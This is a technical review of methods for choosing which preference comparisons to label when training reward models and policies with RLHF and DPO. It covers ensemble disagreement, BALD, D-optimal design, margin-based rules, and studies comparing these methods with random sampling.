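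The entropy of generated text is even easier to obtain, since a language model already calculates a probability for each possible next word. However, entropy measures uncertainty about wording. A model could phrase a good reply to the nervous speaker in hundreds of ways, which gives high entropy even if every version is equally good. It can also produce a false statement with low entropy. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) tested choosing comparisons by perplexity, a measure based on this entropy. Favouring either high or low perplexity gave worse results than the paper's own method, which measures disagreement about preferences.

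All of these estimates can miss an error that every model shares. Suppose ten reward models have learned to favor longer answers, and each gives a long, wrong answer a 95% chance of beating a short, correct one. Total uncertainty is 0.29 bits and the information gain is zero, so neither uncertainty sampling nor BALD would select the pair. Random selection would include such pairs in proportion to how common they are. Gleave and Irving suggest training several language models from scratch to make ensembles more varied, but models that learn from much the same text could still learn the same mistakes.

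### When the most uncertain items are nearly the same

BALD scores each item separately, so its top choices for a batch may overlap. Melo and colleagues found this overlap in the Reddit data that Gleave and Irving had used. The dataset has 92,858 training comparisons between summaries, but they cover only about 14,000 posts. If an ensemble's predictions about summaries of one post are uncertain, many pairs of those summaries get high scores together. Only about 70% of the posts in a typical BALD batch were distinct, and the first batch included some posts more than ten times.

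Their method, BAL-PM, adds a reward for variety:

score = information gain + β × novelty of the prompt

The number β sets how much variety counts. BAL-PM works as follows:

1. A frozen language model converts every prompt and answer into a list of numbers. This happens only once.
2. An ensemble of small networks estimates the information gain for each pair.
3. The system calculates each prompt's novelty. Novelty is higher when the prompt is far from its neighbours in the whole pool, and lower when the system has already chosen prompts close to it.
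4. The system selects the pair with the highest score, lowers the novelty of nearby prompts and selects again, until it has 320 pairs.
5. People label the batch, and the developers retrain the small networks.

The information gain stays the same while the system fills a batch, so only the novelty term prevents repeats. Recalculating the novelty term takes little computation, whereas retraining the ensemble after each label would require 320 rounds of training per batch.

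BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences equally well on the Reddit data. The reduction there was 31% to 33% with language models of 70 billion and 140 billion parameters. On news summaries, which the system had not trained on, BAL-PM needed 68% fewer labels. Plain BALD was no better than random selection on the Reddit data, though it did help with the news summaries.

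With 24,000 labels, BAL-PM also matched a model trained on the whole dataset. Comparing it with random selection gives a better estimate of how many labels BAL-PM saves, because training on a random subset much smaller than the full dataset might also produce nearly the same results.

Melo and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Removing either the novelty term or the information gain made results worse, and replacing information gain with total uncertainty made them much worse. This fits the data, since people who compare such answers typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. A rule based on total uncertainty uses many labels on pairs that people would disagree on anyway.

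Redundancy probably doesn't fully explain why Gleave and Irving found no benefit. They chose each comparison from 16 random candidates, which limits how often the same post can come up, and their disagreement scores predicted error poorly. BAL-PM's results are also limited to summaries. Melo and colleagues measured how well the reward model predicted recorded human choices but did not train an assistant with it.

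### Questions that teach nothing

In theory, BALD should ignore a question that nobody can answer. If reviewers can only guess which of two poems a user's late grandmother would have liked, every model in the ensemble should predict 50%, and the information gain should be zero. But the models first have to learn that the answers are random. Until they do, they may disagree, which makes the label look valuable.

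*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti et al., 2021) found this problem on a large scale in systems that answer questions about pictures. It tested eight selection methods, including least confidence, entropy and BALD, with five models and four datasets. The methods generally did no better than random selection, and sometimes did worse.

The researchers traced this to the data. They trained a model on a full dataset and tracked its confidence in the correct answer to each question. For 25% to 30% of the questions, its confidence stayed low throughout training. Some of these required the model to read text in the picture, and others required outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol on a car. Some had several correct answers, like "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several objects. Labelling errors were too rare to explain the pattern.

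Karamcheti and colleagues call these groups collective outliers. Uncertainty sampling chose them because the models had low confidence, BALD because predictions varied, and methods that select for variety because they differed from the examples already labelled. The models failed to learn from the labels, so these methods kept choosing the same kinds of question. Random selection chose them only in proportion to their share of the data.

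When the researchers removed the half of the pool that was hardest to learn from, the selection methods needed only a half to a third as many labels as random selection. The advantage shrank when they removed only 25%, and shrank further at 10%. This is good evidence that the outliers caused the failure, but developers could not use the same procedure to save labels, because the researchers needed all the labels to identify the outliers.

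Whether an item is an outlier depends on the model. Today's models can read text in pictures, so questions from which the 2021 models learned nothing might be useful now. Similarly, a small reward model may learn nothing from a comparison of two legal briefs that a larger one would learn a lot from.

Garbled text is another risk, because ensemble members have little basis for judging a prompt of random characters and their predictions may vary widely. BAL-PM's novelty term can make this worse, since such a prompt may be far from everything else in the pool. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that nonsensical prompts could get high novelty scores, but they expect better language models to reduce the problem.

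Developers can limit the waste by letting reviewers decline to answer. Christiano and colleagues let people say that they could not compare two clips, and left those pairs out of training. But each refusal still takes a reviewer's time. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest training a second model to recognise items that the main model cannot learn from, and updating it between batches. Developers who use such a filter should still sample some of the rejected items, since an item that is hard to learn from may just be new.

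### Checking the estimates

An uncertainty estimate is only useful for choosing questions if it matches how much the model has left to learn. Researchers usually start with a simpler question, whether the model's predictions are calibrated. For example, they group predictions made with around 80% confidence and check whether about 80% of them are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across all groups.

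*RewardUQ* measured this for Monte Carlo dropout, the Bayesian linear layer, and two kinds of ensemble. It trained reward models with up to 32 billion parameters on three preference datasets and tested them on a standard benchmark. The calibration error was mostly below 0.10, meaning predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by less than ten percentage points on average.

The methods also gave each prediction an upper and lower bound, and the error for these bounds was typically below 0.04. A low error does not by itself show that the bounds are useful, because the measure penalises a bound only when the observed frequency falls outside it. A model that gave every prediction bounds of 0% and 100% would have no error, but its bounds would not help in choosing questions.

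*RewardUQ* therefore adds a combined score that rises when a model is confident and right, and falls when it is confident and wrong. It counts a prediction as confident if the plausible ranges for the two answers' scores don't overlap. No method did best in every setting. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, especially for methods that keep the language model frozen. These did considerably better when the language model had already been trained as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing gains in the combined score, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

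These results don't show which method would choose the best questions, because *RewardUQ* deliberately left out that test. Good calibration is not enough to choose questions well. Gleave and Irving's ensemble made well-calibrated predictions, but the disagreement among its members was a poor guide to its errors. A calibrated prediction of 50% could apply to either the nearly identical replies or the medical pair, and calibration error doesn't measure whether the model has correctly separated reducible from irreducible uncertainty. *ActiveUltraFeedback*, which uses reward uncertainty to choose which answers to compare, lists better uncertainty estimates among its goals for future work.

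Averages can also hide failures on particular kinds of prompt. Suppose a reward model gives each answer a range that should contain its true quality 90% of the time. If 80% of prompts are casual chat and 20% are legal questions, the ranges could be right for every chat answer but only half of the legal ones and still reach 90% overall. A developer would then ask reviewers about too few legal answers, because the model's ranges for them are too narrow. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues that, for this reason, the ranges have to reflect the reliability of each individual answer. It adjusts them using examples drawn from the same source as the training data but kept out of training. In online training, developers would need to collect fresh examples as the policy changes.

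Even if selecting prompts by disagreement beats random selection, the benefit might come from the prompts' difficulty rather than from the disagreement itself. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an experiment to separate these explanations. One policy is trained on the prompts where several AI judges disagree most, and another on the same number of random prompts. A third is trained on prompts with a similar spread of initial scores to the first set, chosen without regard to disagreement. If the first policy does better than the third, difficulty as measured by those scores cannot explain the gain. The pilot results include only the comparison with random prompts.

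## Choosing which answers to compare

Suppose the policy writes eight replies to the nervous speaker. They make 28 pairs, and a reviewer has time to judge one. The developers could show two replies of about the same quality, so the result is hard to guess, or a good reply next to a bad one. Ensemble disagreement can rank the pairs, but it doesn't show which size of reward gap is most useful, or whether the best pair to ask about is also the best for training the policy.

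### How much one comparison reveals

Consider a reward model with a single feature, warmth. An answer's score is its warmth multiplied by a weight w, which the developers want to estimate. If answer A is warmer than answer B by an amount d, the Bradley-Terry model gives:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−wd))

Fisher information measures how precisely a label pins down w. Let y be 1 if the reviewer picks A and 0 if the reviewer picks B. The log-probability of the label is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to w is (y − p)d. A slope near zero means that slightly different weights explain the label equally well, so the label cannot tell them apart. Fisher information is the average of the squared slope. The slope is (1 − p)d with probability p and −pd with probability 1 − p, so:

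information = p(1 − p)²d² + (1 − p)p²d² = p(1 − p)d²

If the true weight is 1, the results are:

| Difference in warmth (d) | Chance that the reviewer picks A | Fisher information | Labels needed to match 100 labels at d = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 223 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 100 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 155 |

When the answers are equally warm, the reviewer is equally likely to pick either one, whatever the weight is. At a difference of 4, the reviewer picks A 96% of the time if the weight is 0.8 and 99% of the time if it is 1.2, so a few labels can hardly separate the two weights. At a difference of 2.4, those figures are 87% and 95%. Moderate differences are therefore the most informative here. Uncertainty sampling would pick the pair with no difference, whose label gives no information about the weight, while picking the largest difference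 would also give less information than picking a moderate one.

The best difference depends on the weight, because information peaks when wd is about 2.4. Developers have to use their current estimate of the weight, which may be poor. If they think it is 0.5 when it is really 1, they will choose pairs that differ by 4.8, and each label will provide 0.19 units of information, less than half the maximum.

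### Covering many features

A real reward model combines many features, so two different answers can get the same reward. Suppose warmth and accuracy both have a weight of 1, and answer A is warmer by 3 while answer B is more accurate by 3. The reward gap is zero, so the model predicts a 50% chance that a reviewer will prefer A. The reviewer's label would still provide a good deal of information about how reviewers trade warmth against accuracy, which a label on two nearly identical answers would not.

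With many features, d becomes a list of differences, z, and the information from a set of comparisons becomes a matrix:

I = sum over pairs of p(1 − p)zzᵀ

This matrix measures how precisely the labels determine each weight and each combination of weights. D-optimal design chooses the set of pairs that maximizes the matrix's determinant, because a larger determinant means a smaller region of weights that are plausible given the labels.

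The determinant also rewards coverage, which means testing many kinds of difference between answers. Suppose developers can label two pairs. If the answers in each pair differ by 2.4 in warmth and in nothing else, the determinant is 0.88 × 0 = 0, because the labels give no information about the weight on accuracy. If the answers in one pair differ only in warmth and those in the other only in accuracy, again by 2.4, the determinant is 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.19. A rule that scores each pair separately would not rank the second set higher.

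In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) apply this idea to reward models for language-model answers and call it active reward modelling. They use the input to the reward model's final layer as the list of features, and the current model's predictions for p. They liken a lopsided comparison to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which shows little about either player.

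Finding the best set is impractical because there are too many ways to choose 200 pairs from 10,000. Shen and colleagues instead start with the whole pool, estimate how much the determinant would fall if each pair counted slightly less, and keep the pairs with the largest effect. This shortcut is fast, but it protects less against overlap, because two copies of an unusual pair get the same score and could both be kept.

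The experiments compared eight selection rules on two datasets, using three language models with two to eight billion parameters. Two classical design rules applied to the final layer gave the strongest and most stable results. Allowing reviewers to compare answers to different prompts made labelling considerably more efficient. These comparisons put the answers on the same scale, but people could find them awkward to make. For example, a reviewer might have to decide whether a reply to the nervous speaker answers its prompt better than a legal brief answers a different one.

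### When the winner is already clear

D-optimal design aims to estimate all the weights precisely, even when more precision would not change which answer the model ranks higher. Zhao and Jun (2026) make this objection in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, both to D-optimality and to the related G-optimality, which reduces the largest uncertainty about any pair. They argue that both rules account for how wide the plausible range for a reward gap is, but not where it lies. If the whole range is above zero, it is already clear which answer has the higher reward.

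Their alternative is to score each pair by how much its range would have to shrink before it no longer included zero:

score = half the width of the range − size of the estimated gap

Three pairs show how this differs from simpler rules:

| Plausible range for the reward gap | Half the width | Estimated gap | Zhao and Jun's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| −0.3 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
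| −1 to 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A rule based on width alone picks the top pair, even though its winner is clear. Uncertainty sampling picks the middle pair because its estimated gap is closest to zero. Zhao and Jun's rule picks the bottom pair, where the winner is unclear and there is still a lot to learn.

The criticism applies less strongly to Shen and colleagues' version of D-optimality, because the factor p(1 − p) gives lopsided pairs less weight. But that version still has no direct way to stop once the winner is known.

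Zhao and Jun proved that the difference can be large. In their example, each of n pairs tests a separate feature, and every pair has a reward gap of 1 except one, which has a small gap, ε. A G-optimal rule spreads labels almost evenly until there are enough to tell which answer in the hardest pair is better, so it needs on the order of n/ε² labels. Zhao and Jun's rule stops labeling the easy pairs early and needs on the order of n + 1/ε². With n = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

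They also tested the rule on a public set of human comparisons from Anthropic, training a single linear layer on a frozen language model with 50 new labels at a time. Over 50 runs, reward models trained on the rule's selections predicted held-out choices better than those trained using random selection, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal design or two other methods. D-optimal design did well early but improved little later, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. The reward models also picked the best of eight new answers, and two larger reward models judged the results. These judgements generally favoured the new rule, though its advantage over D-optimal design was small and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

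The weakness of this approach is that it counts every wrongly ordered pair as equally bad. If two replies differ by 0.01 in reward, choosing the worse one loses only 0.01 in reward, but proving which is better could take thousands of labels. Zhao and Jun defend the goal on the grounds that a reward model should rank all the answers, not just identify the best one. That is reasonable when the gaps between answers matter to users. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model would improve the policy trained on it.

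### Evidence for small gaps

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) measured the policy directly in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*. They used DPO to train Llama 3, a language model with eight billion parameters. After an initial round of training, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts. The researchers scored each answer by how much more likely training had made it, which is the relative probability that DPO uses. The margin is the difference between two answers' scores.

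Training on the pairs with the smallest margins worked better than training on random pairs, and training on the pairs with the largest margins worked worse. This held both for choosing one of the 28 pairs for each prompt and for choosing which prompts to label. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to 15,000 others made the policy worse. Over three rounds of online training, the policy trained on small-margin pairs kept improving, while the one trained on random pairs improved at first and then declined.

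Yang and colleagues also found some benefit in labelling more pairs early. When they used half the prompts in the first round and a sixth in the last, GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to its own 13.5% of the time. An even split gave 13.1%, and the reverse order gave 12.1%. Later rounds train on answers from the improved policy, so early labels can raise the quality of later data.

A reward model supplied all the labels in these experiments. It can label a close pair as quickly as an easy one, and its label will be the same every time. A person may need much longer to judge a close pair and may still be guessing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for this difficulty, so their results probably overstate the value of close pairs for human reviewers.

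Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) derived a similar rule in a different way in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*. They consider how strongly DPO would update the policy if the reviewer chose A and if the reviewer chose B. They then divide the average of these two strengths by their standard deviation to get the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare return with risk. Here, the ratio is meant to find pairs that will produce a substantial update whichever answer the reviewer chooses.

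The formula reduces to something much simpler. If p is the chance of A winning according to the policy's own probabilities, the update is proportional to 1 − p when A wins and to p when B wins. If both results are treated as equally likely:

Sharpe ratio = 1 / |2p − 1|

This is 1.1 at 95% and 2.2 at 73%, and it grows without limit as p approaches 50%, so it is a small-margin rule. A second version weights the two results by their predicted chances, which gives 2√(p(1 − p)) / |2p − 1|. This also falls steadily as p moves away from 50%, so both versions rank the pairs in the same order. That would explain why they performed about equally well.

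The simplification also shows that the overall strength of the update cancels out of the ratio, so two identical answers would get the highest possible score even though training on them would change nothing. Volume removal, the robotics method that could ask people to compare a movement with itself, had the same flaw. It may matter little in a dataset with few duplicates. On two datasets of recorded human preferences, with one candidate in six selected for labelling, the method raised win rates, as judged by GPT-4o, by up to 5% over ordinary DPO.

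### Evidence for large gaps

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when it can already write a better answer than either. They first tested this on the number of bold headings in an answer. Their model averaged 5.9 headings before this training. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, while using DPO to train it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised it to 81, because the model turned nearly every word into a heading.

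The policy had learned how the better answer differed from the worse one, and its own answers went much further in that direction than either example. This is useful if the better answer is more accurate, but if it is also longer, the policy may learn to write very long answers.

To study real quality differences, Geng and colleagues used seven models from the Qwen 2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each of the 21 possible pairs of models, they trained an eight-billion-parameter policy on the pair's answers, always treating the larger model's answer as better. GPT-4o rated samples of the answers from 1 to 5. The policy's results improved as the average gap between the two models' ratings rose to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

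Training a policy to prefer answers from a model with three billion parameters over those from one with 1.5 billion raised its average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training it instead on an existing dataset with stronger answers and GPT-4o labels, which cost about $10,000 to annotate, raised the score to 63.0. GPT-4o agreed that the larger model's answer was better in only 80.5% of pairs, so a clear average difference between the two models' answers was enough to improve the policy even though many individual labels were doubtful.

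*ActiveUltraFeedback* turned this finding into selection rules for comparisons. Its pipeline has five steps:

1. Thirty models from 12 families each answer every prompt in a batch.
2. An ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model predicts a score for each answer, with a lower and an upper bound.
3. A selection rule chooses two answers to each prompt.
4. A language model rates both answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they follow instructions. The one with the higher average becomes the preferred answer.
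5. The researchers retrain the ensemble on all the labels so far and move to the next batch.

Two of the rules are new and favor pairs with a large gap in score. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws a plausible score for every answer and picks the highest, then makes a fresh set of draws and picks the lowest. Because the draws are random, it sometimes tries answers whose quality is uncertain. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap between one answer's upper bound and the other's lower bound, without any random draws.

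InfoMax, an older rule, picks the pair of answers for which the chance of one beating the other is most uncertain. Suppose the plausible scores are 2.5 to 3.5 for answer A, 0.5 to 1.5 for B and 0 to 3 for C. InfoMax compares B with C, because B's chance of winning could be from 8% to 82%. DeltaUCB compares A with C, because their scores could differ by as much as 3.5. DRTS would usually compare A with either B or C.

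The researchers tested the resulting data in two ways. They trained a policy with DPO and averaged its gains on four benchmarks, which covered mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality. They also trained a new reward model and measured its gain on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Both models started from the same eight-billion-parameter model.

| Selection rule | Answers rated per prompt | Mean gain of the policy after DPO | Gain of the reward model on RewardBench 2 |
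|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DRTS | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| MaxMin (best and worst of all 30) | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen (same two models every time) | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

*ActiveUltraFeedback* treats a difference of at least 0.008 for the policy, or 0.02 for the reward model, as significant. The large-gap rules did significantly better than random selection in both tests. InfoMax did significantly worse than random selection for the policy, and its lead of 0.019 for the reward model was just below the threshold. DRTS and DeltaUCB did about as well as MaxMin or better, although MaxMin needs ratings for all 30 answers. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from the new rules beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs.

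More than half of DRTS's advantage over random selection came from AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark for general answer quality. The number of labels also leaves out the computation needed for 30 models to answer every prompt before the rule can choose. Because a language model supplied the labels, the experiment doesn't show how the rules would perform with human reviewers.

### Why a useful label can be a poor training example

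When developers train a reward model, they use each comparison as evidence of what reviewers like, so a surprising result between two strong answers can correct the model's estimate. In DPO, the same comparison also trains the policy directly, so if both answers are excellent, the policy learns in part to avoid an excellent answer.

Geng and colleagues may have observed this directly. Their policy became worse than before training when they trained it to prefer answers from the largest Qwen model to those from the models with 32 billion or 14 billion parameters. During training, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers fell. They suspect that this fall does the most harm when both answers are much better than the policy's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

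A large gap in quality also reduces label noise, because almost any reviewer will choose the better answer. But such a predictable label gives the developers very little information, so a pair can be an excellent training example even when human judgment on it adds almost nothing. DeltaQwen uses no human labels. It always compares answers from two Qwen 3 models, with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. Its policy still made the largest gain in the table.

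Its reward model gained by far the least, well below random selection. This supports the distinction between evidence and lessons. A policy can learn from the data to write more like a large model and less like a small one, but the data contain no judgments about the many other ways answers can be better or worse. A reward model could fit every label just by recognising the two models' styles.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of large gaps, because DeltaQwen's pairs are also less varied than those chosen by the other rules. *ActiveUltraFeedback* attributes DeltaQwen's weak reward model to this lack of variety. DeltaQwen also did much worse when the researchers replaced DPO with two other preference-training methods, IPO and SimPO, while DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best. Random selection also did well with those methods, given enough data. So whether a pair makes a good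 training example depends partly on the training method.

DeltaUCB's result is harder to reconcile with the distinction. Its reward model beat that of InfoMax, which picks the most uncertain comparisons, by 0.042. This suggests that the most uncertain comparisons aren't always the best evidence. Fisher information may partly explain this, because in the one-feature example the most informative pair had a fairly predictable winner. DeltaUCB also takes uncertainty into account, since a wide range makes a large gap possible. Large-gap pairs may therefore be good evidence as well as good lessons, if they come from varied sources and the winner isn't certain in advance.

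### Gaps across a whole prompt

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) looks at prompts instead of single pairs. For each prompt, the policy writes five answers, and a reward model predicts the chance of each answer beating each of the others. Preference variance is the variance of these chances. It is zero if every comparison is even and approaches its maximum of 0.25 if every comparison has a clear winner. "Are you an AI assistant?" has low variance because the answers will be similar, whereas "How to hack a computer?" has high variance because the answers could range from a refusal to full instructions.

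The researchers proved a limit on how strongly a prompt can change the policy in DPO:

size of update ≤ C × (preference variance)^(1/3)

C depends on the model and the length of its answers. The limit exists because when every comparison is a toss-up, labels for and against each answer push the policy in opposite directions and largely cancel out. But the limit is loose, and cutting the variance from 0.25 to 0.001 lowers it only by a factor of about six. High variance also allows a large update but doesn't guarantee that the update will be large or useful.

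In experiments with two language models and two sets of prompts, training on the half of the prompts whose answers had the highest variance in reward scores worked at least as well as training on a random half. On one measure of answer quality, the advantage ranged from 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points. This fits the idea that models learn well from clear differences between answers, especially since each training pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt. However, the same reward model measured the variance and chose the winners, so selecting for high variance also selected the prompts on which its labels were most clear-cut.

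Choosing prompts by preference variance also did better than choosing them by the largest reward gap between any two answers, in all six combinations of dataset and reward model that Guo and colleagues tried. The two rules differ when one answer is unusual. If four answers are equally good and the fifth is terrible, the largest gap is large, but six of the ten comparisons are between equally good answers, so the variance is only about 0.10. The policy may rarely repeat a single bad answer like this. When all five answers clearly differ in quality, the policy has more to learn about how to answer that prompt.

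Guo and colleagues also trained a policy on only the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance. It won 37.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 36.4% for a policy trained on all the prompts. They describe the dataset's original labels as human, but *ActiveUltraFeedback* attributes the ratings to a language-model judge. The result is therefore better evidence that many prompts in the full dataset add little to training than that the method would save human labels.

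### Two kinds of gap

The results for small and large gaps conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers measured different things. Yang and colleagues' margin measures how far the policy's own probabilities separate two answers. The gap in *ActiveUltraFeedback* is a separate model's prediction of how much the two answers differ in quality. A pair can have a small margin and a large quality gap if the policy hasn't yet learned to favour the better answer.

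DPO's formula suggests that pairs with a small margin and a large quality gap should be the most useful. Its updates are weaker when the policy already predicts the label. For example, a correct 95% prediction produces an update only a tenth as strong as a 50% prediction does. A small margin therefore leaves room for learning, while a large quality gap makes the policy more likely to learn the right thing. A rule could select pairs with both, but it would need its own test.

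The sources of the answers also differed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* chose among answers from 30 models of very different abilities, where large differences in quality are easy to find. Yang and colleagues compared answers from one policy, which may all be of similar quality. With a single policy, a large margin may mostly reflect what the policy has already learned. Even among large-margin pairs, the policy's ranking agreed with the labels only 61% to 63% of the time.

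Developers who train a separate reward model can use different pairs for learning what reviewers prefer and for training the policy. They can ask reviewers about varied pairs with uncertain winners, train the reward model on those labels, and then use it to find pairs with large quality gaps for training the policy. Developers who run DPO directly on the reviewers' labels need pairs that serve both purposes. For them, comparing two excellent replies of similar quality to the nervous speaker could take a reviewer careful thought and still make the policy worse.

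## Whether selected questions beat random ones

Random sampling needs almost no computing and no uncertainty estimates, so a selection rule is only worth using if it gives better results. Two studies from 2026 compared the approaches for language models that learn from new labels during training, with opposite results. A Google DeepMind team used a method that includes selection and needed only a tenth of the labels to match ordinary RLHF. Researchers in South Korea and Canada found that selection took 20 times as long as random sampling and brought no consistent gain.

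### A tenfold saving in labels

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained Gemma, a language model with nine billion parameters, on up to 200,000 varied prompts. Their best method repeats three steps:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks, attached to the reward model, predicts the winner of each pair. For each prompt, the pair on which the predictions vary most goes out for a label.
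3. The labels update the reward model, and the reward model updates the policy, before the next 64 prompts.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this policy did as well as one trained by offline RLHF on 200,000. In the offline method, the starting model writes all the answers that get labeled, and the policy learns only after all the labels have been collected. The two methods therefore differ in much more than how they choose pairs.

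The team's plain online method is a better baseline for judging selection because it also generates 16 answers per prompt and updates both models after every batch, but picks the two answers to label at random. Both online methods did much better than offline RLHF. Asghari and colleagues credit online training and selection with "enormous gains" each, but they show the plain online method's results only as a curve. They give the tenfold figure for the whole method and don't state how many labels selection alone saved.

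Two of their examples suggest why selection could help. For a prompt asking whether a comment about water in food is positive or negative, the pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." A random draw will sometimes pick a pair like the first, wasting a label.

The experiment used a simulator instead of human reviewers. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices scored both answers, and the simulator then drew the winner at random using the Bradley-Terry probabilities. The same simulator judged the finished policies. The result therefore shows how quickly a policy can learn the simulator's preferences, which may be simpler or more consistent than those of a group of people.

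The paper also projects a 1,000-fold reduction in labels, with one million giving the same results as one billion. This projection extrapolates from curves fitted to the measured win rates. For offline RLHF, it extends to 5,000 times the largest number of labels in the experiment.

### Active Preference Learning

The other study tested a method called Active Preference Learning, which Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, designed for DPO. The full version works as follows:

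1. Draw a large random batch of prompts and estimate the entropy of the policy's answers to each. Keep the prompts with the highest entropy.
2. Write two answers to each remaining prompt and calculate the gap between their scores, using the relative probabilities that serve as scores in DPO. Keep the pairs with the largest gaps.
3. Get labels for those pairs, train the policy and start again.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the second step as choosing the largest gaps, while *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as choosing the smallest. The original paper supports the first description, since Muldrew and colleagues call the gap the model's "certainty" and give priority to pairs where it is high. They wanted to find pairs on which the policy is confidently wrong, because DPO makes its largest corrections there.

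Nobody knows which confident predictions are wrong until the labels arrive, and DPO barely changes the policy when a confident prediction turns out to be right. If the policy's 95% predictions are right 95% of the time, the average strength of their updates is 0.095, compared with 0.50 for a 50% prediction. If they are right 62% of the time, the average is 0.39. Confident pairs produce stronger updates on average only if most of the confident predictions are wrong. This calculation ignores how much the two answers differ, which also affects the size of an update and may favour pairs with large gaps.

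The method worked better than random sampling in its first tests. Muldrew and colleagues trained two models with about 800 million parameters each, one to write positive film reviews and one to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 supplied the labels, and the team repeated every experiment nine times. On film reviews, the full method reached an 89% win rate with 512 labels, while random sampling reached 88% with 768. On summaries, the full method reached 59% with 512 labels, against 56% for random sampling. Entropy alone did about as well as random sampling, so the researchers recommended using only the gap.

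The reversed rule also has some support. Xu and colleagues compared selection rules on school mathematics problems using the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. After four rounds, accuracy was 34.6% with random selection and 39.4% when they selected for high entropy and then for small gaps. If their experiments matched their description, opposite versions of the second step have each beaten random sampling in at least one experiment.

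### No consistent gain over random sampling

Oh and colleagues tested the original version, with large gaps, in online DPO. They used four language models of up to seven billion parameters and three sets of 10,000 examples covering harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The labels came from three reward models of varying quality and from three sizes of GPT-5. They measured how often the trained policy beat its starting version, according to the AI rater in use, and how the policy's accuracy changed on seven standard benchmarks.

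Their full results cover 27 combinations of dataset, model and rater, with three runs of each. Random sampling had the higher average win rate in 17 and selection in 10, but many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. With GPT-5 raters, which should be the most reliable, random sampling did better in all six combinations. In one of these, the policy trained on randomly sampled pairs won 85% of comparisons against the starting model, while the policy trained on selected pairs won 66%. In another, the policy trained on selected pairs won only 49%, so by that measure training had not improved the model.

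With selection, one cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy also took 20.2 times as long as with random sampling (181 seconds compared with nine).

The main exception involved Gemma-2B, a model with two billion parameters, on the harmlessness data. With two of the reward models as raters, random sampling led to collapses in some runs, and benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 10 points with one rater and 12 with the other. With selection, accuracy hardly changed. In one collapse, Gemma-2B's answers shrank from about 200 characters to nothing, while its win rate rose above 70% because the rater scored empty replies higher than most of the starting model's answers.

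However, selection did not reliably protect models. On the general-instruction data, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points on average with either method when a stronger reward model supplied the labels. With another rater, Llama-3.2-3B lost nine points with selection but gained one with random sampling. Each average covers only three runs, so one collapse can determine the result. Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may reduce variation in fragile set-ups, but they don't recommend it as a default.

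### Why the two studies disagree

| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the labels train | A reward model, which then trains the policy | The policy directly, through DPO |
| What the rule selects | Two of 16 answers to every prompt | Prompts, then pairs of answers |
| Pairs it prefers | Those on which 100 networks disagree | Those the policy separates most confidently |
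| Policy size (parameters) | 9 billion | 1.7 to 7 billion |
| Source of labels | One simulator based on Gemini | Six AI raters |
| Selection compared with random | Better, by an unstated amount | No consistent gain |

The different rules are probably a large part of the explanation. Ensemble disagreement tries to measure what the reward model has yet to learn, while a large gap in the policy's own scores mostly shows how the policy already ranks the two responses. Yang and colleagues had found that training on such large-gap pairs was worse than training on random ones, and that small gaps were better. On that evidence, Active Preference Learning was unlikely to beat random sampling. The method in *Less is More* (2025), however, gives low priority to any pair with a small gap, whether the gap comes from the policy's own scores or from an outside reward model.

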